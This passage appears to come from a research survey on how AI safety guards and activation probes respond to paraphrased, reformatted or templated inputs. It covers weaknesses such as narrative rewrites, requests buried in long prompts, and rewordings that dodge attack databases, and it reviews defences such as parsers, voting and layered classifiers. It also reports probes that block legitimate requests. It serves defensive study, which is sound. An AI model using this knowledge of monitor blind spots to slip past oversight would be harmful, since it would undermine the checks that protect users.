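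An agent's explanation can also mislead a guard. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guard that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the results of its tools, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. Including the prose and results made the guard worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The full system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls, but missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions. The guard's instructions are to judge an action by its real effect instead of its surface text, but these tests didn't compare the same action in different forms.

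### Why some guards are steadier

Steadier guards may be better at reading structured data. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general-purpose models and 7 specialised guards on sequences of tool calls. Their scores correlated at 0.80 with performance on a test of spotting invented claims in text based on structured data, 0.63 with coding ability, and only 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards).

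This is consistent with the stability of the frontier models, but Chen and colleagues didn't vary the form of the actions. Seven of their 12 risk types also involve faults such as missing type information or an invented tool name, so skill with structured data was bound to help.

Another possible explanation for StepGuard's stability is its training. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) generated safe and unsafe actions that followed the same history. They also added harmless tasks that used the same tools as the dangerous ones, so the guard couldn't rely on a tool's name as a sign of harm. A guard trained this way should be less likely to flag actions as harmful merely because they all arrive through `execute_bash`. Size doesn't explain the stability, since AgentDoG also has four billion parameters. But Demirkiran and Ernstberger compared only five specialised guards, so they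 couldn't identify what made the difference.

Developers can also train a guard on several forms of the same case. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 cases into prompts, replies, conversations and records of one or more agents at work. They trained a small guard to represent different versions of a case similarly, and penalised it for being more confident on one version than its reliability on the others justified. On three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or safety policies, its F1 score averaged 45 points higher than that of the guard they started from. Its average on ordinary prompts and replies fell by only 0.35 points.

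The gain is large, but much of it may come from first exposure to agent data, since the original guard was designed for prompts and replies. The versions also contain different evidence about a case, and the benchmarks don't present the same action in several forms. The result therefore doesn't show that UniGuard would give the same verdict on a JSON call and the equivalent shell command.

### Restoring the original form

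A more direct repair is to convert each action back to JSON before the guard reads it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger's parser does this in forty lines of code. It eliminates the effect of the Python and shell forms because the guard receives the same input as before.

The parser was bound to succeed here because the program that produced the code followed reversible rules. A real script may compute its arguments as it runs or launch another program, in which case there is no single JSON call to restore. Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that their parser isn't a defence for arbitrary code. It also can't convert the sentences back.

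*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attempts a more limited repair for real shell commands. It puts each command into a more standard form without running it, then applies rules about what the command does and which files it affects. It blocks commands it can't parse if they contain strong signs of danger. A language model judges only borderline cases. On 549 commands, CARE caught 75.9% of the dangerous ones and blocked 0.9% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 3, which wasn't designed for this task, caught 39.6% and blocked 1.2%. Much of CARE's performance comes from its rules, not the standard form alone. Removing the rules about what commands do lowered the F1 score of the version without a language model from 85.0 to 58.3.

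*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes how to handle commands that a parser can't fully interpret. A strict parser decides which commands may run without asking the user, while a looser one looks for commands to refuse. If the strict parser can't read every character exactly as the shell would, the system should ask the user, a requirement that the system described in the paper doesn't yet meet. This rule means more interruptions for unusual but harmless commands.

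Even a perfect parser recovers only what the agent is trying to do. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that an action's safety depends on whether it stays within the authority the user granted, and that the text of the call doesn't show what that authority is. They propose checking each action separately against the user's permissions. For example, a JSON command to delete an account may be perfectly clear, but the guard still has to check whether the user allowed the deletion.

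## Probes that read a model's activations

Guards that read text or tool calls can give different results when only the form of the input changes. An activation probe might avoid this problem because it reads the monitored model's internal state instead of the text. If the model interprets two wordings of a request in the same way, their activations should be similar, and a probe that detects one should detect the other.

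But activations also encode the request's wording, its topic and the template around it. A probe trained on skewed examples can learn to detect any of these instead of what it was meant to detect, just as some truth probes learned to detect compliance with instructions.

### Familiar and unfamiliar datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last token's activation in seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy exceeded 98% when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. They then trained probes on Alpaca's harmless instructions plus one of two sets of harmful questions, and tested them on datasets not used in training. They say accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points, but their table shows drops of 4 to 21 points on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, and 56 to 99 points on AdvBench and HarmBench, two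 sets of harmful requests.

A badly placed threshold can't explain all of this. For Gemma-3-27B, one probe flagged 10.2% of Dolly's harmless instructions but none of the HarmBench requests. For four of the seven models, probes trained on the same data flagged a smaller share of both harmful sets than of Dolly. A likely reason is that the harmful training examples were questions while the harmless ones were mostly instructions, a skew much like the one in the toy example. AdvBench and HarmBench consist mostly of instructions, so a probe that had learned to flag questions would miss them.

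Wang and colleagues ran several controls to find out what the probes had learned. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the familiar data. The datasets therefore differ in wording, although this doesn't prove that the probes use those differences.

In a second control, GPT-4o kept each prompt's structure but replaced the harmful words with harmless ones, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench without changing their meaning, and accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe flagged 79% of the harmless AdvBench versions before rewording and 4% after.

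That is strong evidence that phrasing affects the verdict. However, GPT-4o had been instructed to choose replacement words that sounded or looked like the originals, which produced some odd sentences, and the rewording may have repaired those sentences as well as changing their style. Only harmless prompts were reworded, so the experiment doesn't show how many paraphrases of harmful requests the probes would miss.

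Probes at the first, middle and last layers all did badly on unfamiliar data, and a small neural network handled the word-swapped prompts about as poorly as the linear probes. Yet when Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were safe, the models classified 96.5% to 100% of each original dataset correctly. The models could apparently detect the harm that the probes missed. A fairer comparison would also have included the models' answers on the word-swapped prompts, which were much harder for the probes.

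### Finding a harmful request in a long prompt

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training prompts were short, but real users can submit a whole codebase. They therefore also tested the probes on prompts designed to approach the model's limit of about a million tokens, placing the harmful request before, after or between blocks of code. The request stayed the same, so the result depended heavily on how the probe combined information across tokens.

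The simplest probe averages over the prompt's n tokens, where xⱼ is the activation at token j:

s = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ

An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others. It first passes each xⱼ through a small neural network to get yⱼ, then computes

s = Σ aⱼ(v·yⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ) / Σ exp(q·yₖ)

The learned vector v scores each token, and q determines that token's weight. The full probe sums several such scores, each with its own v and q.

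The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes this weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result:

s = maximum over t of [Σ aⱼ(v·yⱼ) / Σ aⱼ], with both sums running over the ten tokens ending at t

Suppose ten harmful tokens each score 5 and every other token scores −1. The plain average is 2 in a 20-token prompt but −0.94 in a 1,000-token prompt. The rolling window gives 5 in both cases, because one window contains only the harmful tokens. Longer prompts also dilute an attention-weighted average, but less than they dilute the plain average. If each harmful token gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, the ten together receive 60% of the weight among 1,000 tokens, but only about 0.16% among 900,000.

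The results fit this explanation. The first three numeric columns show the share of attacks each method missed, and the last shows false positives on long prompts made from ordinary coding requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text and classified it directly.

| Method | Plain attacks missed | Long-context attacks missed | Narrative attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
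| Linear probe, plain average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 43.39% | 0.0% |
| Selected rolling-window probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 0.7% |

Using the highest token score makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, since each extra token is another chance for one. One probe, which added up the highest single-token scores from 20 heads, caught all of the long-context attacks but also flagged 82% of the ordinary long prompts. Averaging scores over ten tokens before taking the highest greatly reduces the effect of a single stray token.

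An attention probe trained on long prompts also did well, missing only 1.34% of the long-context attacks, but training it took 22 times the resources. The rolling window gave most of the same benefit without any long training prompts.

### Attacks recast as narratives

The rolling window helped much less against attacks written in a different style. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite plain attacks as narratives, and used an automatic grader to check that the new prompts still produced harmful responses. The selected probe and Flash each missed 8.58% of the plain attacks. On the narratives, the probe's miss rate rose by 34 percentage points and Flash's by 12.

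Narrative attacks are a harder test than ordinary paraphrase because they add material to the request, and none of the probes had been trained on them. Text classification was also imperfect, with Gemini 2.5 Pro missing 33.87% of the narratives.

Some of the misses also reflect the threshold, which Kramár and colleagues chose by giving the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate for attacks. Another rolling-window probe, scored by its highest single tokens, missed only 22.97% of the narratives, but it flagged 12.75% of harmless security questions, compared with 6.71% for the selected probe.

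Kramár and colleagues also tried a cascade that passes a prompt if the probe's score is at or below τ₁, flags it if the score is at or above τ₂, and sends anything in between to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower overall weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. At another setting, the cascade beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the ranking is uncertain.

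The gain is also an average over every kind of prompt in the test, and the published figures don't show how much the cascade helped with narratives. If the probe confidently scores a narrative attack as harmless, the cascade doesn't pass it to Flash, which might have caught it.

### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

A probe can classify every paraphrase of a request the same way simply because it detects the topic. Such a probe would appear robust in a paraphrase test, but it would also block legitimate work on the topic. Schwarz (2026) tested for this in *The Entanglement Wall* with 450 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair have the same topic and a similar form, but one asks for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work, such as analysing malicious software during an authorised investigation.

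Schwarz's main probes used the difference in means between 100 harmful AdvBench requests and 100 harmless Alpaca ones. For each request, Schwarz took the highest value of each activation coordinate over the first 64 tokens. They set the thresholds to catch about 95% of a separate batch of AdvBench requests, then applied the probes unchanged to the pairs. The table shows the results for the main set of 70 pairs. The broad test compares other AdvBench requests with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

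| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, pairs | Harmful requests caught | Harmless partners blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal modified | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, refusal modified | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94% | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94% | 69% |

Two of the models were community versions whose publishers had altered their refusal behavior, which might also have changed how the models represent harm. But the three unmodified models show the same pattern, so this change can't fully explain it.

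The probes gave the harmful request in each pair the higher score 83% to 93% of the time, but this wasn't enough for a usable threshold. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 10 and 8 in one pair, and 6 and 4 in another. Both pairs are in the right order, but a threshold of 7 blocks the harmless request in the first pair and misses the harmful one in the second.

Choosing a new threshold using some of the pairs still left an average error of 23% to 33% on the others, with misses and false positives weighted equally. Other classifiers that Schwarz trained on the original AdvBench and Alpaca prompts blocked at most 21% of the harmless partners but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests.

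The main probes flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts, while Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. The two studies used different training data, layers and ways of combining tokens, so neither figure is typical of probes. Schwarz's results show that a probe can have a low false-positive rate on XSTest and still block nearly every legitimate request on a sensitive topic.

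Schwarz trained two text-only classifiers on the same broad data, one using words and the other using short strings of characters. They scored 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test, so a high score there requires little understanding of harm. On the pairs, their scores fell to 0.535 and 0.567. The activation probes scored higher on the pairs, which suggests they had learned something beyond these simple text patterns.

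However, the pairs contain clues in their wording too. The text-only classifiers scored about 0.95 on held-out pairs when Schwarz trained them on the others. In ratings made with a language model, the two requests shared a topic in 93% of assessments but had a similar form in only 72%. The pairs are also synthetic, so the percentages don't estimate how many legitimate users a deployed probe would block.

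### Spelling changes, typos and templates

Schwarz also tested whether surface changes affect a probe when the model can still understand the request. Schwarz made two artificial changes to 151 pairs of requests to Qwen 2.5 32B, each inserting extra characters throughout the text. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.824 to 0.732 with one change and 0.721 with the other, and its detection rate at a fixed threshold fell from 95% to 58% and 62%. Yet when shown both requests in a pair and asked which was more harmful, the model chose correctly about 98% of the time.

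The extra characters pushed every request past the probe's 64-token limit, so the probe read only the beginning, while the model read the full text. This cut-off may explain some of the lost detections. A milder change that altered only common function words left AUROC at 0.821, but it pushed very few requests past the limit, so the comparison can't separate the effect of spelling from the effect of missing text.

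Ordinary typos have a more local effect. According to *Latent Undertow* (2026), a typo shifts the activation sharply at the altered token, and the shift fades quickly over the following tokens. The damage from a typo may therefore depend on how close it is to the tokens the probe reads. The paper also cites an earlier experiment by Yu and colleagues in which altering characters in harmful keywords cut probe accuracy from about 95% to 80% in four open models.

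Probes can miss a harmful request placed inside a template, even when the request itself is unchanged. The probes in *Before the Last Token* (2026) read only the final token of the prompt. They caught 99% of AdvBench requests and at least 96% of HarmBench requests in all three models tested, but missed a substantial fraction of another set of harmful requests when these appeared inside templates designed to defeat safeguards. Lowering the threshold would have caught some of these but also produced more false positives on harmless safety-related instructions. Truth probes that read the last token after unrelated small talk had a similar weakness.

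### Training on more varied requests

The activations may still contain the necessary information despite these failures. Schwarz trained new classifiers on the 70 matched pairs for three of the models, and AUROC on held-out pairs rose to between 0.980 and 0.995. Without further training, the classifiers scored 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of pairs. Those pairs came from a similar process, so some of this success may depend on shared patterns of wording.

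A broader training set also helped, without using any of the test pairs for training. Schwarz collected about 3,000 training requests covering 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, then computed a direction using whitening:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ_harmful − μ_harmless)

Here each μ is a group average and Σ is the covariance, which measures how activations vary within the groups. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight of directions along which requests vary widely whether or not they are harmful. This can't remove every unwanted feature. In the toy example of commands and questions, wording didn't vary within either group, so whitening would not have reduced the weight of wording.

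With thresholds set on separate reference requests, these probes caught 94% to 97% of the harmful requests in the main set of pairs and blocked 16% to 26% of their harmless partners. On a larger set of 217 pairs, they caught 81% to 85% of the harmful requests and blocked 5% to 7% of the harmless ones. This is much better than blocking nearly everything, but the error rate is still high for a system that blocks requests automatically. Schwarz also changed the layer, the template and the way of combining tokens, so the broader data may not account for all of the improvement. The results may also be slightly inflated, because Schwarz chose the method already knowing that it ranked the pairs well.

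Retraining a probe leaves the monitored model's weights unchanged, so the probe is still an inference-time intervention. Circuit breakers are not, because they retrain the model itself to disrupt the internal states that lead to harmful output. A developer can run a probe on a model with circuit breakers, but might have to retrain it because the model's new weights produce different activations.

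### Asking the model to classify the request

Another option is to change what the model is doing when the probe reads its activations. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to classify the input. The probe read the activation at the end of this instruction. The system removed the instruction from the model's memory before generating a reply, so it didn't affect the answer.

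David and Fomin, of the security company Zenity, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. They trained probes on 12 of 13 datasets and tested them on the one left out, to measure performance on unfamiliar attacks. Nine of the datasets contained malicious prompts. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in hundredths, compared with appending nothing.

| Appended text | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
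|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Instruction to read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B, with no definitions | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The instruction to classify inputs as malicious or benign improved results in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. Meaningless labels worked about as well as meaningful ones in Llama and Gemma, so the gain doesn't come from telling the model what counts as malicious. David and Fomin attribute it to the classification format. The wording still had some effect, since asking Llama to classify inputs by length lowered its average AUROC by 0.016.

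In Gemma, the instruction made the directions that separate malicious from harmless prompts more similar across datasets. When a probe trained on one dataset was tested on others, its AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.93. But Llama's AUROC on this transfer test was already 0.93 without the instruction, and Llama still gained the most in the main test. More similar directions therefore explain Gemma's improvement more convincingly than Llama's.

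The benefit also carried over to probes that combine many tokens, including attention probes. Because the method adds only about 29 tokens of processing, it is attractive for products that already use a probe. But the tests used different datasets, not paraphrases of the same request, and a gain in AUROC doesn't guarantee stable classifications at a fixed threshold. AUROC can also fall sharply on individual datasets even when the average improves. On one dataset, the instruction to read carefully lowered Llama's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.63.

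### Reading the reply instead of the prompt

If several wordings lead a model to the same harmful answer, its activations may become more alike once it starts answering. A probe could therefore monitor the reply as the model writes it. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that combines the activation at each new token with its own earlier scores and a summary of the prompt.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to read activations from more than the prompt. Defences such as conditional steering do nothing if a harmful input produces an activation that looks harmless at the chosen layer. This is true almost by definition, and it doesn't show how often such inputs occur. A probe that reads the reply has the same limitation, because the activations there can look harmless too.

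Mitra proposed stopping the reply if a probe on the first few generated tokens detects harm. In November 2026, Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code left the paper's experimental results unsupported. The proposal may still be useful, but those experiments are not evidence that it works.

Schwarz separately tested a reply monitor that compared activations from up to the first 20 tokens of the reply with stored examples of harmful and harmless content. The monitor caught 90% to 99% of the harmful requests in the main pairs, but it also blocked 46% to 74% of their harmless counterparts and 63% to 70% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

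The monitor's ranking was much better than those figures suggest, with an AUROC on the pairs of 0.88 to 0.95, compared with 0.70 to 0.81 for the main prompt probes on the same three models. Much of the problem may therefore come from the monitor's threshold, which Schwarz had fixed at zero. The two methods also used different reference examples, so the better ranking may not be entirely due to reading the reply.

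If a monitor waits for the reply, the user may see harmful text before the system stops it. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) describes an earlier monitor that read the text of replies as they appeared and reached an F1 score of at least 0.95 after about 18% of the tokens. That may be early enough to stop a long set of instructions, but not a one-letter multiple-choice answer.

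### Checking whether a probe detects a template

A reply probe can also learn surface patterns. If every harmful training reply opens with the same eager phrase, the probe may detect the phrase and miss harmful replies that open differently. Mitra's checks for this remain useful despite the problems with the results. They keep some templates out of training. Some of these have the same tone as the training templates but different words, and others have a different tone. The checks count a detection only when the model produced harmful content, so failed attacks don't distort the score.

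Developers should also put harmless requests in the same templates. If a probe flags 95% of harmful requests inside a template but also 90% of harmless ones, it is responding mostly to the template, despite its high detection rate. Varying the template's length can show whether the probe depends on where the request ends.

Mitra also warns against choosing a layer only by its score on the training templates, because a very early layer may score well by recognising individual words. Moving the probe deeper won't necessarily help, since Wang and colleagues' probes failed on unfamiliar datasets at every depth they tested.

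Paraphrases can also help developers find difficult test cases. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) examined monitors that predict a model's behaviour. The monitors performed worse on inputs where a paraphrase changed the model's answer, even though they read only the original wording. These monitors weren't detecting harm, but developers could use the same method to find requests on which a safety probe needs closer testing.

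## Combining several checks or several rewordings

Every guard and probe tested so far fails on some wordings. A developer could try to catch those failures by running several detectors on the same input, or by running one detector on several rewordings of it and combining the results. Both approaches depend on the individual checks failing on different inputs.

### What a vote can add

Suppose five detectors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

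P(majority right) = 10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.94

If all five make exactly the same errors, they amount to one detector and the figure stays at 80%.

The rule for combining verdicts also matters. In the next table, five independent detectors each catch 80% of harmful inputs and flag 5% of harmless ones.

| Rule for blocking | Harmful inputs caught | Harmless inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
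| One detector alone | 80% | 5% |
| Any of the five flags the input | 99.97% | 22.6% |
| At least three flag it | 94.2% | 0.1% |
| All five flag it | 32.8% | under 0.001% |

With identical errors, every row would match the first. Real detectors fall somewhere in between.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap for nine language models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli counted an error when a model disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, then k judges carry the information of

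effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so adding more judges of the same kind would barely help.

The nine-model panel's majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong about 9% of the time.

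Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items that the annotators disagreed on. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) has a similar result on multiple-choice legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

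Combining detectors from different companies may not make their verdicts more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that, among language models judging other models' answers, judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. Mixing frontier models with open-weight ones gave the most independent information.

None of these experiments used safety guards, but Karne's results suggest that guards have the same problem. All four guards Karne tested caught far fewer harmful requests when the wording was indirect, so a vote among them would probably be least reliable on those requests.

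### Voting over rewordings

When one detector judges five independently generated rewordings of a prompt, the formula above applies with 0.8 replaced by α, the chance that the detector correctly judges a randomly chosen rewording of that prompt. But α varies between prompts, which complicates the calculation.

If α is 0.8 for every prompt, a majority vote over five rewordings raises accuracy from 80% to 94%. If α is 1 for 80% of prompts and 0 for the rest, a single rewording is still right 80% of the time overall, but voting doesn't improve accuracy. If α is 0.4 for a prompt, the majority is right only 32% of the time, so voting makes an error on that prompt more likely.

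The choice of rewordings matters more than their number. If a guard misses a request because the wording is indirect, it will probably also miss five paraphrases that are just as indirect. Rewriting each request bluntly might expose the harm, but the rewriter would have to guess what the user wanted and could turn an innocent question into an alarming one.

### Paraphrasing the input

The simplest version replaces the user's text with one paraphrase before the main model reads it. Jain and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as a defense against attacks that append a string of meaningless characters, which a paraphrase would drop.

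*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) revisits paraphrasing for material such as emails that a model reads on a user's behalf. Paraphrasing did not lower the average quality score on harmless prompts, which was 0.305 with it and 0.287 without. It could still lose details from long or complicated prompts without lowering the average, and a cheaper, weaker paraphraser would be more likely to do so. The paraphraser can also refuse a request, in which case the main model never receives it.

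Paraphrasing adds a delay that other checks avoid, because the paraphraser has to finish before the main model starts. A guard can run alongside the main model, and the system can discard the reply if the guard flags a problem.

### Smoothing over several versions

Smoothing makes several altered copies of a prompt, gets a response to each, and takes a majority vote. SmoothLLM, proposed in 2023, changes random characters. Semantic smoothing, from 2024, paraphrases, summarises, translates or reformats the prompt, or replaces words with synonyms.

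SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee assumes that an attack depends on a short stretch of text and stops working after a few character changes. When that holds, α is high and the vote helps. But if the harmful meaning is spread across the whole prompt, the prompt stays harmful after a few character changes or a rewording that preserves its meaning.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested both methods on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, using 100 fluent attack prompts from public sources. Character changes made the attacks succeed more often. With semantic smoothing, the attack success rate was 16.00%, which was 2.67 percentage points higher than with no defence. That increase may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. For each prompt, the copies either all produced safe responses or all failed, so the vote gave the same result as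 any single copy would have. This is the case where α is 1 for some prompts and 0 for others.

The prompts were not tailored to the defences, so an attacker who knew about the smoothing might do even better. But these methods were least designed to stop fluent attacks, and the result doesn't contradict the earlier successes against meaningless strings.

The loss of helpfulness depends on the model. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tests semantic smoothing with five paraphrases on two models that read both images and text. On a Qwen model, smoothing did better than no defence, and the model refused 24% of harmless requests. InternVL3 refused 50% with smoothing and 53% without it, so smoothing doesn't explain its high refusal rate. The larger problem was safety, since the suite of attacks still succeeded 83% of the time with smoothing, compared with 94% for the undefended model.

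Newer smoothing methods try to repair the altered copies before the model answers them. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) reports better results than SmoothLLM on attack success and instruction following. It also tests each defence against attacks adapted to it, which Pratap and colleagues did not do.

### A layered system tested on rewordings

There are few published tests of combined systems on reworded inputs. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports one. One layer of its system compares each prompt with a database of known attacks, so the test used a search to reword 1,440 attack prompts to make them less similar to the database entries. Of the reworded prompts, 48 got past the system's input checks and 20 (1.4% of the total) produced a harmful response. The original wordings had succeeded 4.9% of the time.

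Evading one layer didn't defeat the others, but this result doesn't show that the system handles paraphrases better than originals. Rewording may have stopped many of the attacks from working, as the paper suggests, and running the reworded prompts on the unprotected model would have shown how many still worked. The search also targeted only the database, so a search against the whole system would be a harder test.

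### Converting documents to one format

A wrapper can also remove variation by converting every document to the same format before a model reads it. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*. They gave commercial document-reading services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba the same medical, social and financial cases as plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV (a plain-text table format). On average, the decision changed with the format in 41% of cases.

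On two of the four datasets, taking a majority vote over three runs in the same format reduced the share of inconsistent cases by only 7.08 percentage points, while converting each document to the format that had worked best for that service and task reduced it by 44.21 points.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks. Conversion removed nearly all the inconsistency on those datasets, from a starting rate of about 44.3%, but it was bound to do so once every version became the same file. Parsing tool calls back into JSON has the same built-in advantage. Accuracy is the better test. On one dataset, the OpenAI service answered 69.93% of cases correctly from CSV and 98.67% after conversion to Markdown. Voting couldn't have produced this large gain, because repeating a run in a bad format mostly repeats the error.

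The best format differed between services, so a developer would need to find it separately for each guard and check it again after updates. The tests also used ordinary decision tasks and fairly old models, and included no safety classifier. Another problem is that if a guard reads the converted document while the main model reads the original, the guard can't check anything lost in conversion.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

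Anthropic combines a probe with a guard model in a system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe. It targets help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe monitors every exchange as Claude writes its reply. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads both the prompt and the reply, and the system combines the two scores:

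final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

The system ran in the background for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system would add roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic calls the 0.05% rate an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, compared with the 0.38% published for the original system in 2025. In the paper's own comparison of four systems, the previous generation had a rate of 0.073%, which makes the drop about 32%. A version with two classifiers and no probe had a lower rate, 0.036%. The 0.05% also includes all flagged traffic, some of which may have been harmful.

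Anthropic paid people to look for ways past the system. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. No attack worked on all eight. This is strong evidence that the system is hard to defeat, but weaker evidence that adding the probe made it harder, because the version without a probe had five such vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up one or none about 48% of the time.

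The people searching for failures surely tried many wordings and formats, but the paper's main text has no test that pairs each prompt with paraphrased or reformatted versions and counts how many verdicts change. The search measures how hard it is to find a failure, not how often an ordinary rewording moves an exchange across the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence that the probe and the classifier complement each other. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier searches, the classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with a second classifier's. A noisier detector would also correlate less, but combining the probe with the classifier reduced attack success more than combining the two classifiers, so the probe must have added useful information. They chose the weights for this comparison on the test data, although equal weights did nearly as well.

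The two stages could still share blind spots. The probe learned from scores that another Constitutional Classifier assigned to the same kind of synthetic data. If that classifier underrated the harm in some style of wording, the probe could have learned the same mistake. The second stage also can't correct a miss by the first, as in the Gemini cascade that Kramár and colleagues built. If the probe passes 5% of harmful exchanges without escalating them, the system catches at most 95%.

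### Claude's self-assessment

In another Anthropic method, the model that held a conversation also judges it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, append a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. The check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. It runs after the response, so it helps Anthropic find misuse but doesn't stop that response from reaching the user.

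On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. The 78% measures agreement with another language model, and the share of harmful conversations caught could be higher or lower. Suppose the stronger classifier flags 800 of 1,000 harmful conversations, and self-assessment catches 624 of those 800. Its true detection rate is then between 62%, if it misses all of the other 200, and 82%, if it catches them all.

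The two detectors could easily miss the same wordings, and such misses would not affect the 78%. Using the same model twice adds a risk, because a wording that hid the harm when Claude answered might hide it again when Claude assesses the answer. Seeing the finished reply and being told explicitly to consider safety should both help. Anthropic also reports that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed, so self-assessment doesn't miss everything they miss. The headline figures don't compare reworded or reformatted versions of the same conversation.

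A 1% false-positive rate is better suited to ranking conversations than to blocking them. If 1,000 in a million conversations were harmful by the reference classifier's standard, self-assessment would flag 780 of them along with about 9,990 harmless ones. The priority score therefore matters a great deal to reviewers.

### The classifier added to Fable 5

Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way past its cybersecurity safeguards and the US government imposed export controls. The model returned on July 1 with a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported over 99% of the time.

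The 99% figure covers only that one technique. Anthropic doesn't say how many cases there were or how much their wording and format varied, so the figure can't be read as a detection rate for cyberattack requests in general, or for paraphrases of them. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, but the announcement gives no figures from their tests.

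Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A paraphrase that makes a harmful request look somewhat safer may still fall inside this margin and be blocked. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding. It reduces the inconvenience by sending blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and telling the user.

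The classifiers are one of several layers, which also include Claude's training to refuse and later analysis of usage patterns. Anthropic argues that these layers are much stronger together than separately, but the announcement doesn't measure how often they fail on the same request.

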